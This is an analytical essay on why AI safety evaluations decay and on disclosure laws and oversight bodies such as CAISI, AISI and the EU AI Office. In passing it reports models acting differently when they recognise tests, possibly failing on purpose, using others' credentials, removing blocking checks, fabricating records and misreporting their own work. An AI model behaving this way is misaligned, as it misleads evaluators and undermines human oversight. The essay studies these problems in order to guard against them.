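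Studies of other models also disagree about the size of the effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% in how often they complied. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models followed rules more often when told someone might be monitoring their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

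An evaluator therefore cannot correct a safety score by subtracting a standard amount for evaluation awareness. The right correction could be large or close to zero, and for the six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied, the evaluator would have to add to the score.

### The measurement-trap argument

Gasser and his co-authors use such findings to argue that better tests cannot solve the problem alone. Their argument has two premises.

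- T1: Measures of AI systems decay under optimisation, because developers and models adapt to whatever evaluators reward.
- T2: Replacing a decayed measure treats a symptom, since the replacement will decay in the same way.
- Conclusion: institutions must govern the measures themselves, and keep checking whether each one still tracks what it is supposed to track.

Gasser and colleagues think AI makes the old problem worse because no human has to study the test and work out how to beat it. They write that models adapt during an evaluation. If they mean that models learn from the test, this is wrong for most current models, whose weights stay fixed between updates. The results affect later versions only if a developer trains on them or uses them to decide what to change. But a model can still use what it learned earlier to recognise a test and adjust its behaviour during it.

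One remedy Gasser and colleagues propose is to use several measures that constrain each other. If a supervisor scores a chatbot only on how many dangerous requests it refuses, a chatbot that refuses everything gets 100%. The same chatbot gets zero on a second measure, how many harmless requests it answers. Anthropic did something similar when it reported both kinds of result for the new Fable 5 classifier. Gasser and colleagues oppose combining such figures into one score because that would hide the trade-off. Somebody then has to decide how many refused harmless requests a blocked attack is worth, and Gasser and colleagues accept that extra measures will not remove the need for judgement.

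They also want every major evaluation framework to have an expiry date, after which it would be invalid unless someone showed that it still worked. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep using an old test. But it could leave a supervisor with no valid test if the replacement is late, and AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy range.

An oversight body would keep reviewing its measures between their expiry dates. It would look for scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that become hard to tell apart, benchmark gains that do not appear in real use, and signs of contamination. SWE-bench Verified would have triggered at least two of these warnings. Gasser and colleagues want reviewers to ask why a measure failed before replacing it, because the replacement may fail for the same reason.

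### Does every measure decay?

Campbell's own examples suggest that the decay depends partly on what people gain from a number, although Gasser and colleagues call it inevitable. He observed that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures despite elaborate safeguards but widely trusted the census, which had few. Jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while little had depended on the census until recently. He also noted that the American cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, although officials used it to make decisions. A government statistics bureau compiles that index, so the people who gain from a high or low figure do not produce it.

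Contamination occurs when test questions or answers reach the developer's training data, so keeping them secret prevents it. A developer can optimise for a score without seeing the questions, but it needs a reason to care about the score and some idea of what the test rewards. A model may also recognise that it is being tested because the scenario is too tidy or the data look artificial. This evaluation awareness can arise even if the model has never seen the test and there is no reward for that particular test.

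| How the measure fails | Example | Does hiding the questions help? | How evaluators can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions leak into training | SWE-bench Verified | Yes, while they stay hidden | Compare scores on new questions of equal difficulty |
| Developer designs for the score | Volkswagen | Only if the developer cannot predict the form of the test | Measure performance in ordinary use |
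| Model recognises the test | OpenAI's six models | Very little | Compare behaviour in the test and in real use |

Some measures also remain valid when developers optimise for them, because a model can't easily score well without having the ability being tested. If a developer trained a model to break into many networks like Zero Energy, the model would score better on AISI's range and would also be more dangerous. The score would mislead only if the model had practised on that network or found a fault in it. A model that recognised the test could still fail on purpose, so a low score is easier to fake than a high one. Tests of tendencies are easier to game, because a model that behaves honestly whenever it suspects a test may not be honest elsewhere. E2 is therefore most secure for success at tasks that are hard to fake, and least secure for good behaviour.

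The premise that replacement treats only a symptom (T2) is also too general. SWE-bench Pro failed largely because many of its tasks were badly made, and a more careful benchmark could avoid that. Gasser and colleagues' comparison with the Hubble Space Telescope has a similar weakness. Hubble's main mirror was about two microns out of shape because the instruments that checked it were wrongly calibrated, and nobody had set out to beat them. The comparison supports independent cross-checking, but it provides little evidence about how evaluations decay when developers and models adapt to them.

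Even so, the conclusion does not need such strong premises. If measures fail only sometimes, whether through gaming or bad workmanship, somebody still has to notice the failures. OpenAI had been using SWE-bench Verified to help track capabilities under its safety framework, so the audit mattered for safety as well as marketing. The company both conducted and published the audit voluntarily.

### Hidden questions, rotation and real use

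Evaluators already have partial technical remedies, such as keeping test questions private. The American testing unit, CAISSI, worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale has not released the questions because, its policy head Max Fenkell argues, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models generally got 50% right and the best about 67%, so the test can still measure improvement. In July 2026, CAISSI's parent agency, NIST, announced an evaluation platform that will also grade models using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

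Test questions become harder to keep secret once evaluators use them. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so evaluators who put a question to the model also send it to the developer. They have to assume that the question may end up in training data unless the developer agrees not to keep it or the evaluators run the model on their own machines.

Evaluators can limit adaptation to a test by rotating its questions. Suppose an evaluator has 600 questions and uses 100 in each round of testing, then retires them. The supply lasts six rounds, but each result is less precise. If a model answers 60% of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 for all 600. The batches may also differ in difficulty, so an apparent improvement could come from an easier batch.

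Keeping tests secret or rotating them does not stop a model from recognising a test. More realistic scenarios help for a while, but OpenAI has found that an environment that seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, according to Infobae. Models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for misconduct (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Infobae reports that the audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. OpenAI has also begun to track the gap between its safety tests and real use, much as the road tests did for Volkswagen's cars. The West Virginia researchers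 could get hold of a car and drive it, but Hsu and Arnesen needed OpenAI's records of real use, and outsiders can repeat their comparison only if the company lets them.

### Who should keep the test secret?

A developer can write a test and keep it out of its own training data. Even if it does so scrupulously, outsiders have to take its word for it, and the developer has an interest in the score. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. If the public is to rely on a hidden test, it therefore needs to be kept by someone outside the companies whose models are tested.

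Guarding the test questions doesn't require a new public body, since CAISSI already exists and a university or private company could also do it. But someone has to make sure the keeper has no reason to leak the questions or make them easier. Scale builds testing infrastructure for private companies as well as governments, so its independence depends partly on who pays it. Fenkell himself says the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

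Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified, and others can check its findings, because the problems and tests are public. If DualChem has similar defects, few people outside Scale and CAISSI could find them. A hidden test therefore needs a second set of independent reviewers who can see the questions without publishing them. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were teaching.

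A similar review began in November 2026, though it covers OpenAI's internal tests and takes place at the company's invitation. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff of Transluce, a research organisation, are to spend six weeks examining whether those tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire have agreements for related work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. If Transluce finds that a test no longer measures deception, it can tell the public, but OpenAI will decide whether to keep using the test.

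## Disclosure rules and whether anyone can use what is disclosed

The last premise of the evaluation argument (E3) is that published results lead to action. Even an honest, accurate result helps only if someone outside the developer can act on it.

For a disclosure rule to work, the firm has to report truthfully, and somebody has to read the report, understand it and be able to respond, for instance by refusing to buy the product, suing or imposing a fine. If any of these steps fails, the others achieve little. Legislators also intend different rules for different readers.

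| Rule | What firms disclose | Intended readers | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audits of hiring tools | Job seekers; the city's consumer and worker agency | Applying elsewhere; fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, critical incidents | The public; for incidents, the state's Office of Emergency Services | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the Attorney General can seek |
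| New York State's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Safety frameworks, model reports, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Demands for information and fines under the AI Act |

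### Kinds of opacity

Whether a reader can understand a disclosure depends on what makes the system hard to understand. In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in algorithms. A company or state may keep the algorithm secret. Most people cannot read code. And a machine learning model can combine so many factors that even an expert with full access cannot follow how it produces a result.

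Disclosure deals with secrecy directly. It helps people who can't read code only if an expert explains the disclosed material to them. It helps least with inherent complexity, since publishing a model's billions of weights would not explain why it rejected a loan application.

Rost adapts this scheme to the institutions that govern algorithms. He keeps secrecy as a category and divides complexity into two forms. He still calls the first complexity, where each system is understandable but there are too many to review. The second is epistemic opacity, where overseers have no reliable method of verification. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but overseers have nothing comparable to count or measure when they assess an AI model's abilities. Lack of expertise, the remaining category in Burrell's scheme, contributes to both forms.

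Rost then adds three forms of his own. Regulatory opacity arises when a standards body turns a legal word such as "fairness" into a technical specification without the public debate that produced the law. Adversarial opacity occurs when an AI system detects an evaluation and games it. Self-referential opacity occurs when a developer writes the standards for judging its own system, runs the tests and interprets the results.

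| Form of opacity | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The sentencing tool COMPAS | Yes |
| Complexity | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Partly |
| Regulatory | Technical standards for the EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | Frontier models that AISI tests | No |
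| Self-referential | Developers' voluntary commitments | No |

Rost is too pessimistic about the last two. A model that games evaluations reacts to the test, not to the publication of the results. If OpenAI released its records of real use, with users' details removed, outsiders could compare them with its test results, as OpenAI's own researchers have done. Those records may show a model's usual behavior more accurately because the model does not detect a test.

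Disclosure can also help when a developer judges itself. Readers of OpenAI's document on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, could learn of the model's lapses in reporting on its own work. They could then criticise OpenAI's decision to release the model, though they could not change that decision. Rost himself says the problem in such cases is the lack of an outside overseer rather than a lack of information, so "opacity" is an odd name for it.

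### Rost's comparison of six arrangements

Rost rated six governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria. Legitimacy is whether an arrangement justifies its decisions in terms that the people affected could accept. Accountability is Bovens's combination of information, debate and judgement. Corrigibility, as Rost uses the word, is whether outsiders can correct or stop the AI system. The other three criteria are whether affected people can contest decisions, whether authority lies at the right level of government, and whether the arrangement can withstand stress.

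| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | 3 |
| FDA regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | 3 |
| International nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strong | Strained | 2 |
| AISI | Strained | Adequate | Failing | 4 |
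| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | 6 |

The comparison between AISI and the FDA bears most directly on E3. AISI publishes evaluation reports and gives away its testing software, and Rost credits it with more transparency than any voluntary regime. He still rates it as failing on corrigibility because it cannot order a developer to change a model or block a release. The FDA also makes information public, but its advantage on this question comes from its legal powers, which include recalling devices.

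Rost, the only rater, identifies three ratings that another analyst could reasonably change. He also rates the design of each arrangement rather than how well it works in practice. More seriously, the study cannot separate the effect of capable AI systems from the effect of weak institutions. The FDA has regulated since 1906 and mostly reviews narrow medical tools, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023 and cover the most capable models in the world. Excluding the commitments, as well as nuclear inspection (which Rost includes only as an analogy), leaves counts of 3, 1, 3 and 4, which Rost concedes would not support even a hypothesis that strain increases with capability.

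### Local Law 144 and the missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 offers better evidence because researchers have checked what happened after it took effect in July 2023. The law covers software that screens job applicants or helps decide whom to promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. In theory, job seekers will then avoid employers with biased tools, which should encourage employers to choose fairer ones.

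The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, 40%/50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

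For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for these disclosures in the autumn of 2023, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice about their tools. Most searches ended without a result, after viewing an average of 17 pages for notices and 19 for audits.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Two employers could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit, because the other gave the software's score less weight. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of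 the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

Some employers probably withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry said in interviews for a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditing firms said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Those clients had a good financial reason not to post, since an unfavourable ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Losing could cost much more than the city's penalties, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year.

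Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although not all such software would fall under the law. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because an audit can contain many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count.

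### Why the published audits were hard to use

A job seeker who found an audit would have struggled to learn much from it. Some audits used test data instead of real applicants' records, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores at random. Others pooled data from several employers, so a reader could not tell how the tool treated applicants to the company that posted the audit. The city's rules contributed to this variety. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

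Missing data made the ratios themselves uncertain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. To see how much this could matter, the researchers worked out the highest and lowest possible selection rates for each group. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* applicants, and *x* more applicants could belong to the group, its true selection rate lies between these limits:

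*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose another 50 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, it advanced 40 of 150 women, or about 27%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women the tool advanced, it advanced 90 of 150, or 60%, and the ratio rises to 1.2. So the published figure of 0.8 is compatible with either severe bias against women or a clear advantage for them.

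On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. If they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the share would fall to 28%. Even then, a favorable audit would be weak evidence that a tool is fair. One auditing firm nevertheless reported that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

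### What the city's own agency missed

The audits were intended for the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, as well as for job seekers. The New York State Comptroller's office examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Comptroller's findings, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

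Both teams read the same documents, so secrecy and complexity can't explain the difference. The problem was therefore how the department read them. It didn't use its workbook for reviews of this kind or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. This supports the view that disclosure needs an institution that can interpret what is disclosed, though in this case the institution already existed and didn't use the expertise available to it.

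The department was also unlikely to receive the complaints it relied on. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enforcement action under the law. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

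Those changes should help the department judge the audits that employers publish, but they will help less with those that employers withhold. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to start investigations on its own initiative or to demand documents, so it may never learn that an unfavourable audit exists.

### What frontier developers must disclose

The newer laws on frontier models avoid some of these faults. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it (more than 10²⁶ operations), so a developer has less room to decide that the law does not apply. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and when they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic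 risks. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details but must explain why.

Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. An agent that got into a foreign government's website, as in the Medicare case, would not automatically qualify, and the law does not require the developer to tell the victim. As Rost notes, the law requires reporting but gives nobody authority over deployment.

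New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. Its most useful addition may be the new office in the Department of Financial Services, because specific officials will be responsible for assessing large developers, whereas Local Law 144 left much of that kind of work to job seekers.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties. Companies that accept its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They also report serious incidents. The public may see only summaries of the frameworks and model reports. Officials with technical training can therefore read details that journalists don't see, but outsiders have little chance of noticing what those officials missed.

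It is hard to judge how well these duties have worked so far. Anyone can read the frameworks and model reports that developers publish under SB 53, but incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the state does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot count the reported incidents or see whether officials acted on them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

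Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured voluntary disclosure since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on whether they disclose each of 100 pieces of information, such as the energy used to train a model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it fell to about 41 the following year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

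Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers replaced many indicators and, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several others harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. Scores also fell at companies that had taken part before, by 29 points at Meta, 14 at OpenAI and 5 at Anthropic, but the new indicators affected those companies too. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

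Most of the companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model with a high benchmark score solved the problems or had already seen them, which was the problem with SWE-bench Verified.

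Companies also choose to publish what flatters them. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a finding from Stanford's separate AI Index that almost every leading developer reports detailed results on capability benchmarks, while reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains spotty". Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the transparency ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one.

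The index provides some evidence for E3. After the critical first edition, companies that took part in the second published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, partly because the researchers now asked them to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. But companies responded to low transparency scores by disclosing more, which is easier than making a model safer. The 2025 edition also appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether a legal duty works better than a public ranking.

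### The case for disclosure anyway

Disclosure rules have the advantage of speed. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. Local Law 144 took effect more than a year and a half after it passed, which is still fast compared with building a new regulator. The audit trail that American regulators wanted after the Flash Crash took more than 14 years.

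A disclosure rule also takes less work for the government, which can require a report without first deciding how dangerous a model must be before anyone intervenes. Some of the work passes to readers. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the Local Law 144 audits, and the 2025 transparency index took its team a year.

Defenders can add that disclosure helps people the legislators didn't have in mind. A court can compare a developer's conduct with the promises in its published safety framework. An insurer can review the framework before setting a premium, and a journalist can notice when the company quietly weakens it. Later regulators benefit too. According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index influenced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and a bill in Congress. Even the employers who hid their audits lend this argument some support, since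 they would have had less reason to hide documents that nobody could use against them.

Many of Local Law 144's failures also came from poor drafting, and the next legislature could avoid them without creating a new public body. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and in a standard machine-readable format. Employers would have to keep old audits available, because some had replaced the 2023 version with the 2024 one at the same web address. A legislature could also make every large employer state whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it claims an exemption, on what grounds, so that researchers would know how many audits to expect.

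Even under better-drafted rules, employers would still have a reason to hide bad results. A legislature could bar lawsuits over published audits, though *Null Compliance* notes that no federal agency has offered such protection. More employers would then publish unfavourable audits, but rejected applicants could no longer use them in court. To keep that remedy, legislators would have to give someone the power to demand audits that employers would rather not publish.

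## Strengthening the bodies that already exist

The institution argument begins with the premise that what is missing is a body able to understand and act (I1). Many existing bodies can do part of this. New York City's consumer and worker agency, for instance, had published audits of hiring tools and the power to impose fines, but its staff read the audits badly. To find out what each body lacks, it helps to divide capacity into five parts:

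- Staff: enough people with the right skills, and the money to pay them.
- Access: a way to reach the models, the records of their use and reports of incidents.
- Tools: tests, computing power and software for monitoring.
- Legal power: the right to demand information and order changes.
- Independence: the freedom to reach and publish judgements that developers or politicians dislike.

### The American testing unit

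The US Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, has good people but not many of them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers rate its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reports that the unit receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer also counts part of a government loan, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million, and finds that AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

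IFP, an American think tank, estimates that each technical expert costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and no computing power. IFP calculates that the unit needs at least $26 million a year to run basic evaluations, and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns it. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Claude Mythos Preview came out.

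Even $84 million may be too little. IFP assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could move on to other work. AISI's experience suggests that the updates will be needed sooner, since models solved two successive cyber ranges in 2026.

Some members of Congress want to spend more on the unit. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million, and the senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported it. FedScoop reports that he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the unit would need. Transformer's sources instead say he withdrew it because of a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million.

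The unit has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without a public explanation, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In November the unit still had no permanent director.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the unit to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says that testing continued internally. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) questioned the reported halt in a letter on 26 June, but the unit had not resumed publishing its assessments by November. Some of its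 work has still become public, because Scale has published results from the DualChem benchmark they worked on together. But the unit cannot give orders, so publication was its main way to influence anyone outside government.

The executive order also gave some of the most sensitive work to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director helps set a classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. Developers that choose to take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision.

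CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned in October to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the unit more prominence and money.

### The British institute and the sector regulators

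AISI has more staff than CAISI and better tools, such as its cyber ranges. It also appears to have more influence on developers. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, but none that CAISI had.

Its weakness is that it has no regulatory powers and depends on developers for access, which the White House has reportedly tried to delay. No change in British law could fully remove this risk, because the companies with the most capable models are American and could delay releasing them in Britain.

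AISI is also close to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer regards such links as a source of influence. Closeness to politicians alone therefore doesn't explain why critics worry about CAISI, the American unit. AISI still publishes detailed findings, including unwelcome ones about well-known companies, while CAISI has had to stop.

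Britain's sector regulators have powers under existing law but say they lack the resources to use them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the Information Commissioner's Office, which covers data protection, and Ofcom, which covers communications, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities relating to AI.

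The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, a 35% cut in real terms. Restoring its earlier spending power would take about £26 million. The regulators said the Equality Act already covers most discrimination by AI systems, but they lack the resources to do much more than react after harm has occurred. Regulators have an interest in asking for more money, but the budget freeze is hard to dispute.

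More money would not fill every gap in their powers. None of the three can refuse a new AI product or require its maker to seek approval before release. Ofcom also has no general power over misinformation that is lawful, because Parliament deliberately left it out of the Online Safety Act except where it harms children.

The committee was interested in a dedicated AI regulator, but the witnesses preferred a body to coordinate the existing regulators. They argued that AI has so many uses that people who know each sector should oversee it. Since 2020, four regulators have shared some staff and knowledge through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Such a forum could help the EHRC understand a hiring tool, but somebody would still have to investigate the employers that use it.

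### The EU's AI Office and national authorities

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal powers than either testing unit. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

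In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. That total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and many worked on matters other than the safety of frontier models. The office is also part of the Commission, so it has less formal independence than a separate agency would have, and the Commission wants to promote Europe's AI industry as well as regulate it.

National authorities supervise most AI systems that companies and public bodies use, including high-risk ones such as tools for hiring or assessing credit. The AI Act required each member state to designate its authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. States must also give these authorities enough money and expert staff, and report to the Commission on those resources every two years. Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, the authorities will be able to demand technical documents, receive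 reports of serious incidents and sometimes inspect source code.

National supervisors differ in their capacity to oversee AI. A chapter by the EU-funded EUSAiR project in UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025) lists these disparities among the persistent problems. A company that operates across Europe may therefore face a well-prepared supervisor in one country and a barely functioning one in another, although the same law applies in both.

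### What each body lacks

The following scores are rough judgements, and those for groups of bodies hide large differences between members.

| Body | Staff | Access | Tools | Legal power | Independence | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Weak: skilled but few | Partial: voluntary | Partial | None over releases | Weak | ABC News; Transformer; Hindustan Times |
| AISI | Strong | Partial: voluntary | Strong | None over releases | Partial | Transformer; AISI's test reports |
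| UK sector regulators | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial: no prior approval | Strong | Computer Weekly |
| EU AI Office | Partial | Strong in law | Partial | Strong | Partial | AI Act; European Commission |
| EU national authorities | Uneven | Strong in law for high-risk systems | Uneven | Strong in law for high-risk systems | Required by law | AI Act; UNESCO |

None of the bodies scores well on all five parts, which supports I1. But they lack different things, so one kind of reform would not suit them all. CAISSI needs money and protection from political interference. AISI would benefit more from a guaranteed right of access than from another team of engineers. The EHRC could do more with its existing powers if it had more investigators.

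The scores also show why I1 alone does not justify creating a new body. A new agency could have too few staff, like the EHRC, or lack legal power, like AISI.

### Interpretative supervision

The UNESCO report was produced in a project with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) to prepare supervisors for the AI Act. In one chapter, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute proposes "interpretative supervision", which he defines as "the institutional capacity to understand, contextualise, and act upon AI system behaviour". The chapter presents his views, not UNESCO's.

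Zandermann thinks supervisory staff need to be able to connect a change in a system's behaviour to a legal duty and act on it. He argues that they should stop hoping for a complete explanation of how a model works internally, because they can judge what a system is doing to people without decoding every parameter, just as meteorologists predict storms without tracking molecules. The explanations they use should be testable, so that a supervisor can ask what would happen if some input changed and check the answer.

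He gives the example of a financial regulator that notices a change in loan approvals during an economic downturn. Suppose a lender's model receives 1,000 applications a month from men and 1,000 from women. It normally approves 60% of each group, but after unemployment rises it approves 54% of men and 42% of women. A supervisor who relied on yearly audits would probably do nothing at that point, because the lender passed its last audit and the next is months away.

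Under interpretative supervision, the lender would already be sending approval rates to the regulator. An analyst would first check whether the gap of 12 percentage points could be chance. It is more than five times its standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The analyst would then find out whether the lender had updated its model and ask it to rerun the applications without a suspicious input, such as part-time work. If the gap disappeared, a credit specialist could examine whether part-time workers really default more often, and a lawyer could judge whether using that input was unlawful discrimination. The regulator might then order the lender to stop using the input and review the rejected applications by hand.

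This process needs all five parts of capacity. Zandermann wants "observatory units" of technical, legal and sector experts inside regulators, with the power to start investigations, order repairs or suspend unsafe systems. The units would record each case in an evidence library, so analysts who later faced a similar problem would not have to start from scratch. In transport, such a unit might notice a cluster of near misses by self-driving cars and issue a safety directive before there was a crash.

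Poorer agencies could begin by appointing an AI lead, keeping a simple file of cases and joining an international network. Some training material already exists. RDI's *unesco publicaties* (2025) includes a toolkit and a case study about an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits.

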